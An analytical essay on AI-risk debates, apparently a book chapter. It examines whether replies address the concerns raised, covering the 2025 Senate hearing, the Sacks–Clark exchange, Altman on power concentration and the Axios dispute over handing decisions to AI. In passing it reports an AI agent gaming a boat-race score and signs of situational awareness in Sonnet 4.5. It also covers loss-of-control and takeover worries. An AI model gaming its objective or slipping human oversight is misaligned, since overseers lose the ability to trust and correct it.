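A reply can fail because it misses the concern or because its facts are wrong, and claims about AI can quickly become false. LeCun's claim that a language model offers nothing beyond a search engine was relevant to worries about misuse in 2024 and still is, but the evidence no longer supports it, at least for answering difficult questions in biology. His claim about lab work held up better in mid-2025, but it may not hold for the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

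New evidence can correct a reply that is out of date, but not one that addresses a different concern. For example, someone might respond to the rise in AI-assisted attacks by saying that today's models are still not conscious, or still not as intelligent as people in every way. Both statements could remain true for decades without making any company safer from these attacks.

LeCun's overall view could be defensible even if one of his reasons fails. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) summarises a speech LeCun gave that year as saying, among other things, that fears about AI are overblown. LeCun could defend that view by pointing to countermeasures, for instance, and an opponent would then have to answer that argument instead of quoting his old remarks about search engines.

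People who warn about AI can misuse the same evidence. The break-ins in AISI's tests do not show that AI systems will turn against their operators, because the testers had told the models to attack the network. The result does remove one reason for thinking that a rogue system would be harmless, which is that it couldn't carry out a complicated plan. But a test in which people supply the goal can't show whether a system would form such a plan unprompted.

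## Competition with China and speakers' motives offered as replies to warnings

A person can accept that AI is becoming dangerous and still oppose slowing its development, arguing that a rival country would carry on. Senators and company executives relied heavily on that argument at a US Senate hearing on 8 May 2025. Five months later, a White House official answered a warning about AI by questioning the motives of the company whose co-founder had given it. Both replies could be true without AI being any safer, so each needs a further premise to connect it to the danger.

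### A hearing about winning

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, chaired the hearing. The witnesses were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centres for AI, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The official record is the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025).

Most of the talk about China at the hearing was relevant, because the senators had asked about it. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), the hearing's purpose was to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could "secure U.S. dominance". A witness who responds to a question about beating China by asking for more electricians is answering the question.

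Senators usually moved away from the danger in their own questions, before a witness answered. Tim Sheehy, a Republican from Montana, joked that he slept better "worried about Terminator and Skynet" knowing that these executives were in charge, then asked what they needed from the government to win the race. He later said the scariest thing about AI was that "a nonstate actor" could win and hold more power than anyone else, and asked how to attract investment to America. Altman talked about Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion plan for data centres and other infrastructure. More investment in America might keep a foreign group from getting ahead, but it does not address the risk that a private American company, possibly Altman's own, gains too much power.

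Cruz argued similarly in his opening statement. He said that regulation had greatly slowed Europe's growth, then complained that President Biden had tried to follow Europe with an executive order that "cast AI as dangerous and opaque". Europe's losses are a reason not to copy its rules, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous, because a profitable technology can also be dangerous.

He later asked how harmful it would be "to winning the race" if the government had to approve AI systems in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," said Altman, who had proposed a licensing agency to the Senate two years earlier. His answer fitted the question, which was only about the harm approval would do, and neither man discussed what approval was supposed to prevent. When Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked if self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, but added that he had become more afraid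 of policy going too far. That explains why he had changed his mind about the remedy, but not whether he still had the fears he had in 2023.

Altman went further in his reply to Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, who had put America's lead over China at about six months and asked about differing state laws. He said he didn't think it was "in anyone's interest for us to slow down". Taken literally, this means slowing down would make nobody safer, which does contradict people who warn of catastrophe. But he said it in passing and gave no reason.

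Some of the clearest mismatches are in Altman's written answers after the hearing. Schatz asked why he considered the United Arab Emirates a trustworthy partner. Altman described the country's ambitious plans for AI and said American companies shouldn't "sit on the sidelines", but a government with ambitious plans can still be untrustworthy. He then mentioned export controls and safeguards against surveillance, which are relevant because they would limit what an untrustworthy partner could do. Schatz also asked if he still agreed that shareholders' interests differ from the public's and might conflict with national security. Altman neither agreed nor disagreed. He said that AI led by the US and like-minded countries was the best way to protect America's security, which could be true even if a company's shareholders wanted something harmful. He also cited control by OpenAI's nonprofit, which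 was more relevant to the question.

### Questions about safety that got an answer

When senators asked about a specific harm, the witnesses generally discussed it without bringing up China.

| Senator | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| John Hickenlooper | Could voluntary independent evaluations help check a company's own tests? | Altman: yes, outside testers find problems that the company has missed |
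| Amy Klobuchar | How does OpenAI measure accuracy, given reports that models invent more false information? | Altman: on the whole they invent much less, though the problem remains |
| Amy Klobuchar | How can the law protect people from AI copies of their face or voice? | Altman: nobody can stop people making them, but limits on mass distribution and public education would help |
| Edward Markey | Can algorithms be biased and cause discrimination? | Smith: yes, so Microsoft tests for it. Altman: "Of course" |
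| Gary Peters | How can the industry soften job losses? | Altman: give people the tools early, because the change could be fast |

These answers vary in quality. Klobuchar asked for OpenAI's standards or metrics, and Altman named none, although he disputed the report behind her question. When John Fetterman, a Democrat from Pennsylvania, asked about "the singularity", Altman's answer was about as vague as the worst fear he had described in 2023. He said AI might do things people couldn't yet imagine and called for "humility and some caution".

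Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who warns that AI could kill everyone, found the hearing grim. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he counted "almost zero mentions of any catastrophic risks, zero of existential risks". That is nearly right, though Smith did mention using AI to create a pandemic or a nuclear weapon, but only while answering a question about exporting chips. Mowshowitz exaggerated when he wrote that Altman behaved as if AI had no major downsides, "not even technological unemployment", since Altman had discussed such unemployment with Peters.

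Mowshowitz also attacked a position that Altman had not taken. He quoted a news summary in which Altman called it "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, and asked whether developers were planning not to vet them. But Cruz had asked Altman about government approval. Altman told Hickenlooper that outside testers were "a critical part" of OpenAI's process.

### What a race argument can show

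The race argument is that if the United States slows down by itself, China may catch up. Slowing down also might not work, because a Chinese laboratory could build the system a year after American companies decline to. Both are good points about what to do, but neither is a reason to think a system is less likely to escape control or help someone build a weapon. If anything, the argument makes the danger look worse, because people in a race have a reason to skip precautions.

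The argument about competition with China also has little force against remedies that hardly slow anyone down. Schatz asked about labels for images and music made with AI, and Smith was broadly in favour. Some precautions could help America compete. Smith defined the race as a contest to have the rest of the world adopt one's technology, and he wrote in his testimony that other countries would use American AI "only if they can trust it". If America lost the race by that definition, its companies would lose sales and the country would lose influence, but nobody would necessarily be in danger.

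The argument does address the danger if the speaker adds that a rival's AI would be more dangerous than America's. I think the strongest case for that premise is as follows. Several laboratories are close to building extremely capable AI, and no country can stop all of them. A Chinese laboratory would have to obey the Communist Party, which would use the system to watch and silence people at home and to coerce other countries. The laboratory might also take fewer precautions, and outsiders would find it hard to check. A comfortable American lead would leave time to make systems safe before anyone else caught up, so the world would be in more danger if America alone slowed down.

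Two senators and Altman raised parts of this premise around the hearing. Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, said he wanted the world's AI models to carry American values on privacy, free speech and religion, "not the values of the Chinese Communist Party". Mowshowitz attributes these remarks to Cruz in his paraphrase. Altman told Andy Kim, a Democrat from New Jersey, that a model trained on chips and software from an untrusted source could contain back doors, and asked, "Who knows what it is going to do?" Cruz said afterwards that losing the race would be "catastrophic", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

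Some people who warn about AI also worry about competition with China. The journalist Derek Thompson reminded Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson then asked why private companies should be allowed to build such a thing. Although the comparison supports keeping chips from China, it is a weak argument for leaving American companies alone.

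Young's point about values works best as a reply to concerns about concentration of power and some kinds of misuse. It doesn't answer concerns about loss of control, because a system that nobody can control won't reliably follow American values either. To answer those, the speaker has to argue that Chinese developers would be less careful, or that Americans would use their lead to be more careful. The second argument is awkward for anyone who opposes slowing down under all circumstances, since a lead improves safety only if the leader is willing to give up some of it by slowing down.

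Invented figures show how much depends on the premise. Suppose that if an American company races, it has an 80% chance of finishing first and its system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company takes its time, those chances fall to 40% and 6%. Assume also that a Chinese laboratory finishes first if the American company doesn't, and that only the first system matters.

- If the Chinese system also has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk is 10% with racing and 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 10% = 8.4% without it.
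- If the Chinese system has a 20% chance, the overall risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12% with racing and 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 20% = 14.4% without it.

Racing becomes the safer choice once the Chinese system's risk exceeds 14%. So with this premise, the race argument can be a good reply to someone who wants America to slow down alone. But it isn't reassuring, because the risk is still 12% even when racing is the better choice.

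### A warning and an accusation

In the hearing, Altman argued that America needed to win with products as well as chips and models, and admitted that he was "talking my book a little bit", meaning that his advice would also make money for OpenAI. That is a reason to examine the advice more closely, but it doesn't show that the advice is bad. A public quarrel in October 2025 centered on the same distinction.

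In *Import AI 431*, Clark (2025) published a speech he gave at a conference in Berkeley. He compared people to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are only a pile of clothes or a lampshade. But AI, he said, turns out to be "a real and mysterious creature". (Altman had told the Senate in 2023 that GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature".) Clark added that he was frightened by complicated behaviour that nobody could fully explain or predict, and that this worry didn't depend on whether AI was conscious.

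As evidence, Clark described a recording he and Amodei had published in 2016 of an AI system that was supposed to win a boat race in a video game. It scored more points by circling in the middle of the course, crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. He also cited Anthropic's own tests of its recent model Sonnet 4.5, which had shown a jump in signs that the model was aware of its situation, and said AI systems had begun to write significant parts of the software for their successors. He admitted that they were not yet improving themselves independently, but he couldn't rule out that they would one day want to decide how to design their successors. He asked his audience to listen to the public's worries and to force companies to publish data about jobs, children's safety and misaligned systems.

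David Sacks, a venture capitalist and the White House's "AI czar" at the time, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Regulatory capture usually means that a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Sacks means that Anthropic frightens the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which drives out smaller competitors and open models.

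Even if Sacks was completely right about the strategy, the boat would still have gone round in circles, and AI systems would still be writing code for their successors. Clark's argument from this evidence to future danger may be weak, since a badly designed score in a video game is a long way from a catastrophe, but a critic would have to examine the argument to show that.

### When a motive is evidence

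A speaker's motives do matter when readers have to take a claim on trust. Clark said he was deeply afraid, and that in his own experience AI systems developed more complicated goals as they became smarter. Most readers can't check that experience, so they should give his word less weight if he stood to gain from frightening them.

A profit motive weakens an expert's warning as evidence, and the size of the effect can be estimated. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real. An expert with nothing to gain from warnings would give one with probability 0.9 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. After hearing that expert's warning, the listener should put the chance at 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. An expert who profits from warnings might give one with probability 0.95 if the danger were real and 0.8 if it were not. That warning raises the chance only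 to 0.19 ÷ (0.19 + 0.64), or about 23%. The profit motive makes the warning nearly worthless as evidence, but the listener would still need some evidence that the danger is not real to go below 20%.

A speaker's motive is also a reason to ask what they have left out. Anthropic chooses which of its tests to publish, and a company that wanted to alarm people could publish only the alarming ones. Outsiders can check for this by testing the models themselves.

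Sometimes a motive is part of the concern. If someone worries that a company will release an unsafe system to please its investors, the investors' wishes are evidence about what the company will do. Schatz's question about OpenAI's shareholders was relevant for this reason. An accusation of regulatory capture is relevant for the same reason when lawmakers are considering a bill that the accused company supports.

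Seen this way, Sacks had a separate concern, that a few companies were using the law to gain power over the rest. It deserves an answer even if Clark was right about AI. Sacks was right that Anthropic supported state regulation, since the company had endorsed SB 53, a California bill on AI. Whether the bill would hurt startups depends on whom it covers and what it requires, which anyone can check in its text. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it is a poor example of a law against startups. But Sacks had blamed Anthropic for a much wider wave of state laws, and we can't judge that claim from one bill.

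### Anthropic's answer

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week after Sacks's post, the company published Amodei (2025), *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. In it, Amodei agreed with recent comments by Vice President JD Vance about AI's benefits. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he also listed Anthropic's work with government agencies, called for "policy over politics", and said everyone involved wanted America to secure its lead. The Decoder adds that he took a hard line on China and stressed that Anthropic doesn't do business with firms linked to the Chinese state.

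These points don't answer the charge, though they may have been good politics. A company can agree with the White House about China and still lobby for rules that hurt its competitors. Close work with government agencies is an especially odd defence against an accusation of regulatory capture, since a company trying to capture a regulator would want to work closely with it. In his remarks about America's lead, Amodei answered a concern about motives with an argument about the AI race, much as Altman had when Schatz asked about shareholders.

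Semafor's technology columnist, drawing on long experience of corporate spin, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". If that is right, it counts against Sacks's suggestion that the fear was a commercial tactic. But sincere people and companies can still be wrong about AI or support bad laws.

### Critics with investments

People who warn about AI also point to their opponents' money. In the same speech, Clark said that some people were "spending tremendous amounts of money to convince you" that AI was just a tool. Even if they were, the spending doesn't show that they were wrong, so Clark's remark doesn't answer their evidence any more than Sacks's accusation answered Clark's.

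The same goes for Sacks's career as a venture capitalist. Someone might dismiss his complaint about state laws by saying that he has money in startups. That would be a reason not to take his word for the damage the laws do, and would raise a fair question about conflicts of interest in his government job. But the laws would cost startups just as much if he had no investments.

Mowshowitz guessed that Altman had changed his position since 2023 because he was representing his business and fitting in "with the vibes". That explanation is plausible, and it is a reason to trust Altman's assurances less. But it doesn't show whether government approval would be disastrous, which depends on how long approval would take, what it would cost and which problems it would catch.

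Sacks was still making his accusation in August 2026, when Fortune reported it alongside a complaint that Amodei had turned the public against AI, and that this hostility was making business difficult for AI companies and could endanger American leadership. The complaint combines a race argument with an attack on the speaker. It is an objection to giving the warning, which could have all of these effects even if it were true.

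### From "hoax" to "guardrails"

President Trump used both kinds of reply in the autumn of 2026, while moving towards some acceptance of rules. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). This addresses a stated danger directly, because extinction is less likely if the fears are baseless. But by using the word "hoax", he also accused people of deceiving the public. The accusation adds nothing to the denial, since Clark's fear could be mistaken without being a hoax.

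On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force (*Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, Washington Examiner, October 2026). Setting one up suggests that there is something to manage, but it isn't an argument about any particular danger.

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). This is a moderate race argument. He limited how far guardrails could make the country fall behind, but didn't say which danger they were for. Someone could take this position whether they believed that extinction was a real possibility or still believed that the risk was a hoax.

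Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). He now accepted that AI posed some kind of danger, but "bad elements" could mean criminals, biased software or machines that escape control, so it is unclear which concern he had accepted. Of these statements, only "hoax" took a position on a specific danger. The later ones were more welcoming to people who worry about AI but engaged less with what those people had said.

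Trump's talks with President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that month may matter more for the race argument. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that he said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", though he gave no details. If both countries accept the same limits, neither has to fall behind. Someone who objects to slowing down only because China won't do the same would then have to argue about whether China could be trusted to keep the agreement, and how anyone would check.

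## Wide access and human oversight offered as replies to worries about who decides

Even if the United States and China agreed on limits for AI, people could still worry about who would set the limits and who would run the systems. Company leaders tend to answer that humans will stay in control, or that everyone will be able to use the technology. Both answers could be true even if a few people made all the important decisions.

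### Three meanings of control

In these arguments, "control" can mean human oversight, which is people's ability to stop or correct an AI system. It can also mean control by a few, where a small group decides what everyone else's AI does, or personal control, which is a person's ability to direct their own life.

Suppose one company runs all the AI in a country. Its engineers can shut down any system within a second, so human oversight is excellent. Its customers use the systems to learn languages, start businesses and leave jobs they hate, so they have more personal control than before. But the company's owner decides which political questions the systems will answer and whose loan applications they will turn down. If a customer complains about the owner's power, citing human oversight or customers' personal control doesn't address the complaint.

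Wide access is also possible without human oversight, for example if a million people each owned a powerful system that nobody could stop. Control by a few would then be unlikely.

### Access without a vote

Companies often describe wide access as "democratising" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four things that people mean by this:

- Democratising use makes AI easier for a wide range of people to use, for example by lowering its price.
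- Democratising development helps more people take part in designing and building AI, for example with tools that require no programming.
- Democratising profits spreads the money that AI companies earn, through taxes or donations.
- Democratising governance spreads influence over whether, how and by whom AI should be used, developed and shared.

Democratizing AI's use, development and profits is mainly a matter of widening access. Democratizing its governance is different, because the public may decide it wants less access. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratization”?*, Seger compares this to speed limits and controls on guns and medicines, which democracies adopt even though they restrict what individuals can do.

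A customer with access to a model can decide what to ask it, but the company still decides what data to train it on, what it refuses to do, what it costs and when to replace it. A bus pass similarly lets people ride wherever the buses go without giving them a say in the routes.

Customers have some influence. They can complain or switch to a competitor, if there is one, and Seger and colleagues note that companies release products partly to learn from how people use them. But the company decides what to do about the complaints, and people who never use the product have no such influence, even if the product affects them.

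Letting people download a model doesn't resolve the worry about who decides either. Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and its chief executive said he trusted the community more than "a centralized, unelected entity". Seger finds this ironic because a single company had decided on everyone's behalf to release a system that people could also use to make damaging fake pictures.

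Some critics see wide access as part of the problem. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies without the public's consent. A company that responded by offering its technology to more people would be doing more of what Torres objects to.

Seger and colleagues suggest that AI companies could share decision-making by delegating some decisions to panels of randomly selected people, who hear from experts before making recommendations. They also quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who hoped that many people would share in the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance. By listing access and governance separately, Altman implied that sharing one would not automatically share the other.

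### Altman's interview with David Senra

Altman talked about both power and access in an interview that the podcaster David Senra released on 23 August 2026. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports his fear that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI, leaving everyone else without a say. He said that "the right approach is for people to deeply control the future" and predicted the greatest ever "boom in people starting smaller businesses".

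Altman seems to have offered the small-business boom as an answer to the question of what the industry should tell the public, not to the fear about who decides. According to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Says AI Industry Has Failed To Explain Its Benefits*, he was criticising the industry for spending years on extinction and job losses without explaining AI's benefits. He thought it should have offered people "more power and personal freedom", and small businesses were his example. The boom is relevant to that question. It would be a mismatched reply to the fear, because someone could open a bakery with AI's help and still have no say in what OpenAI builds, and it can look like one when a news story puts the two next to each other.

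The two are loosely connected. Altman contrasted his message with a parody of the industry's usual one, "dear peasants, we will bequeath upon you these gifts". The joke is about companies deciding things for everyone, whereas starting a business is about personal control. A listener could easily conclude that more small businesses would mean less power for AI companies.

According to the introduction to 新浪网's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of the interview, Altman wants OpenAI to be a platform that offers one AI service for people and companies and lets developers build their own products on top of it. A small business built on that platform depends on OpenAI's prices and rules.

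It is also unclear how much AI has contributed to the boom. Americans filed more than three million applications for new businesses in the first half of 2026, the most for any first half in data going back to 2005. But The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* notes that the rise began during the COVID pandemic, years before chatbots were usable. Axios (2026) judged from its own experience that AI makes a real difference to only a very small percentage of people, those who have ideas and can act on them.

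Altman's remark that people should "deeply control the future" does respond to his fear, but it gives an aim without a way to reach it. Wheatley takes him to mean that social choices, rather than companies' wishes, should steer AI. The introduction on 新浪网 adds that he wants to make AI safer by releasing it into the real world, reporting accidents and correcting mistakes. That may improve safety, but unless a regulator steps in, the company that released the system also decides what counts as a mistake.

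Altman also argued that fear of losing control of AI could lead to control by a few. He said that people who were very nervous about the risks might conclude, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." This is a fair objection to some remedies. If a government allowed only two companies to build advanced AI, on the grounds that only they could do it safely, those companies would gain great power. But this objection is not a reason to think that AI will stay under human control.

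Wheatley and TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* both took the remark as a dig at Dario Amodei of Anthropic and as opposition to government regulation. The quoted words don't go that far, and *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026) reports that Altman welcomed a federal safety framework three weeks later.

### Access as a direct answer

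In an earlier interview, Altman did answer a question about power by talking about access. In Singju Post's *Transcript OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's interview on Tucker Carlson Show*, Carlson suggested that the technology would give Altman more power than any living person. Altman replied that he used to worry a lot about AI concentrating power in a handful of people or companies. He now expected "a huge up leveling" of people, though he said his view might change again.

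This reply works only if people outside the AI companies gain about as much power as the people who run them. Suppose an ordinary customer starts with 1 unit of power and the head of an AI company with 1,000. If AI multiplies everyone's power by ten, the head of the company is still 1,000 times as powerful as the customer. But if the customer gets a version that multiplies power by ten, while the head of the company keeps one that multiplies it by 100, the advantage grows to 10,000 times. The customer is then much easier to dominate, despite being much better off than before.

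Altman may well believe that the gains will be roughly equal. If so, his answer is relevant, but whether it is true depends on what the companies keep for themselves.

### Two dangers in one post

*Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most* (Scribner, 2026) summarises a post that Altman published on 14 September 2026 about two ways that AI could go very badly. One was that humans would lose control of AI, which he called "unacceptable". He said that safety techniques had to stay ahead of the models' capabilities to prevent this. The other was that AI would give one person, company or country enormous power. He warned that a person or company might use it "to impress their worldview onto everyone else". He wanted a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people gained too much control.

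This is far more specific than the worst fear he described to the Senate in 2023. Because he separated the dangers, anyone can ask which of them a proposal would reduce. Better safety techniques, for example, reduce the danger of losing control of AI but do nothing to stop one company from gaining too much power.

The federal framework that Altman welcomed could help with both if it made companies test their systems and limited how they used them. But it would strengthen a government, and Altman had included countries among those that might become too powerful.

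In November he was still talking about two ways that AI could go "really wrong", according to TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*. By then the industry was arguing about another possibility, that AI might end up in charge because people had willingly handed it their decisions. Max Tegmark had raised this possibility before the Munk Debate in 2023.

### Taking power and giving it away

The argument became public on 25 November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI.

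Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, and Altman both supported keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that one warned against a "handover" of society and the other against a loss of "agency and control". These warnings directly answer anyone who wants AI to take over decisions, but they don't address the worry about control by a few people, because the humans in charge could be the executives of one company.

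The concern was that people would give power away to AI systems. Anthropic said that it trains its model, Claude, not to undermine human oversight. If the training works, Claude will not take power against people's wishes, but an AI system that respects their wishes has no obvious reason to refuse power they offer. If a town council votes to let an AI system set its budget every year, for example, the system can accept without undermining anybody.

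A further premise would make Anthropic's statement relevant. If an AI system never resists oversight, people can take back the decisions they have handed over, so handing them over is less dangerous. But people can do this only if they notice when something goes wrong, agree that they want the decisions back and still know how to make them. After 20 years, the council may not employ anyone who can draw up a budget.

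Amodei gave a more direct answer later that day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying he does not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI, and that "it's absurd to suggest that I do". He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never sacrifice self-determination for efficiency or security. This addresses the worry about giving power away, because he rejected the two most likely reasons for doing so.

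Amodei contradicted only part of what Axios had reported, though. Some employees reportedly thought both that people should hand over decisions and that they would. He denied that people should, but his denial gives no reason to think they won't, since people often do things they shouldn't.

Democratic processes don't rule out a handover either, because a parliament could vote for one. AI would arguably still be subject to democracy as long as the next parliament could easily reverse the vote. Otherwise, one generation's vote would bind all later generations.

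### Governing and doing tasks

Amodei opposed AI that governs but had mixed views on AI that carries out tasks. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios's second story, gives his examples of such tasks as "AI driving a car, designing a cancer drug, or writing software end-to-end". He said that giving AI more independence in this work was clearly desirable in many cases and would save a lot of lives.

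The distinction works well for the car, which makes life-and-death decisions without governing anyone. It is harder to apply to a system that decides which prisoners get parole, because each decision is a task, but a few thousand of them amount to a parole policy.

Writing software is a difficult case too, because some of the software is AI. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic said Claude was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September and was speeding up development of its next model. Amodei seems to see the difficulty, since he also said it might make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems by itself.

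### Was Axios's account fair?

Amodei complained that nobody who had carefully read his writing or interviews could reasonably have reached the conclusion he was rejecting. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that he also accused rival AI leaders of "vibes-based" positioning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he accused them of relying on slogans, and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed. Axios stood by its report.

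Amodei was in effect accusing Axios of a straw man, and he had a good case against its wording. The headline was about "surrendering human free will", but handing over decisions is a much smaller step. Someone who lets a pension fund choose investments still has free will. Another title for the article referred to an "Anthropic vision", although the report attributed the view to some of the company's employees. Augustus De Morgan had warned critics against attributing some members' opinions to the whole party.

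His case against the substance was weaker. The Straits Times points out that his post did not address his previous remarks. The distinction between governing and doing tasks might explain those remarks, since driving a car involves life-critical decisions, but he did not say so. Axios could also have been right about the employees even if it had completely misunderstood Amodei.

### The best case for wide access

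A better argument for wide access than "up leveling" is that a group that wants to dominate everyone else needs AI that others can't match or resist. If many people and organisations have systems about as good as the group's, they can detect its propaganda, defend networks against its attacks and compete with its businesses. And if new techniques spread quickly, as Yann LeCun has also argued, the group loses any lead before it can do much with it. The concern depends on a group having AI that others can't match or resist, and wide access makes that less likely, so this is a relevant reply. According to *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), Altman also opposes having only one superintelligence.

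There is some evidence that AI does spread quickly. Seger and colleagues describe how Google researchers withheld the code for an image-making technique because people might use it to mislead viewers. One person reproduced it within 11 days. When Meta limited its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, somebody leaked it a week later. Wheatley reported in August 2026 that Chinese companies had matched the best American models with models that anyone can download. That slightly overstates their progress, since the best of the Chinese models are still some months behind.

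How much a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the best systems double in ability every year, a six-month lead makes the leader's system about 1.4 times as capable as its rivals'. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. A leader whose AI speeds up its own research might also pull further ahead.

However, Altman admitted to Senra that he had expected GPT-4 to disrupt the software industry quickly and had underestimated how long people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same way. If these habits remain slow to change, turning better technology into power over other people will also take a while, and competitors can use the time to catch up.

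The argument also requires the systems to be independent of one another. If a billion people rent the same model, they all depend on one supplier, which can raise the price, cut people off or change how the model answers. It would also be odd to rely on that supplier's model to expose what the supplier was doing.

People also need computing power. Altman told Senra that building enough of it was becoming one of the most expensive infrastructure projects in history. If a company can run a million copies of a model and a newspaper can run ten, the newspaper is unlikely to be much of a check on the company.

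### Open weights and misuse

None of this requires open weights. Several companies with closed models could stop any one of them from dominating, as long as they didn't merge or collude. But that would still leave control with a few, which is what Altman told Senra he feared. To be protected, everyone else needs access that those companies can't take away. Open weights provide that access for models already released, although a developer can still keep its next model closed. A law guaranteeing access or a publicly owned model might also work. Wheatley notes that OpenAI's most powerful models are closed, though it released two open ones in 2025, and that Anthropic had released no open models.

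The drawback of open weights is misuse. If 1,000 organisations had a model that could cause a catastrophe, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of trying to cause one in a given year, the chance that at least one would try that year would be about 63%. With only five organisations, it would be 0.5%.

Supporters of wide access can reply that the other organisations would use their own systems to stop the attack. If they stopped 99 attempts out of 100, the yearly risk would fall from 63% to about 1%, which is still twice the risk from five organisations with no defence. This comparison leaves out the chance that the five would dominate everyone else. Someone who thought that chance was high could reasonably prefer the 1,000.

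People can sometimes benefit from an AI system without having access to it. Seger and colleagues' example is a drug discovery tool that mostly pharmaceutical researchers need, but that others could use to find toxins for chemical weapons. If only a few authorised researchers could use the tool, everyone could still have the medicines. Restricting access is fairly easy to accept here because discovering drugs gives the researchers little power over anyone. It would be much harder to accept for a system that could run an army or an election campaign. Somebody has to weigh the risk of misuse against the risk of domination for each kind of system, and Seger and colleagues argue that democratic decisions should take priority over any general commitment to wide access.

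## How often opposed speakers contradict each other

Individual exchanges can't show how common mismatches are, because people tend to remember and quote the strange ones. Koçak and colleagues took a more systematic approach in their study of Lex Fridman's podcast (revised September 2026), comparing the conclusions of optimistic and pessimistic guests and counting how many pairs contradicted each other. The count helps show whether people who seem to be on opposite sides are disagreeing about the same thing, but it doesn't measure how often replies are mismatched, since the guests were mostly not answering one another.

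### From podcast episodes to pairs of conclusions

The researchers used episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026, apart from two that were unavailable. Language models did most of the work. For nearly every task, one model from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic worked separately, then OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their results and made the final decision. The procedure had six steps:

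1. The models summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation.
2. From each summary, they extracted the guest's conclusions and the premises behind them. This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk.
3. They assigned each conclusion to between one and three topics, and labelled it optimistic, neutral or pessimistic on each.
4. Within a topic, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one, unless both came from the same person.
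5. The models judged whether one person could hold both conclusions. If so, the pair did not count as a disagreement.
6. For the remaining pairs, the models looked for the particular premises that clashed.

The models sorted premises into five types. The examples below are their paraphrases of what guests said.

| Type of premise | What it states | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | AI is good at recognising patterns when it has a lot of data |
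| Forecast | What will happen | AI will make many jobs go away |
| Causal | What leads to what | Automation produces gaps in wealth |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is preferable |
| Definitional | What a word or category covers | True connection means being deeply seen and understood |

For 76.0% of the conclusions, the argument included at least one premise the guest had not stated. The models added these premises by assuming that the guest was reasoning coherently. For example, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine and said it would require complex software that has no bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely.

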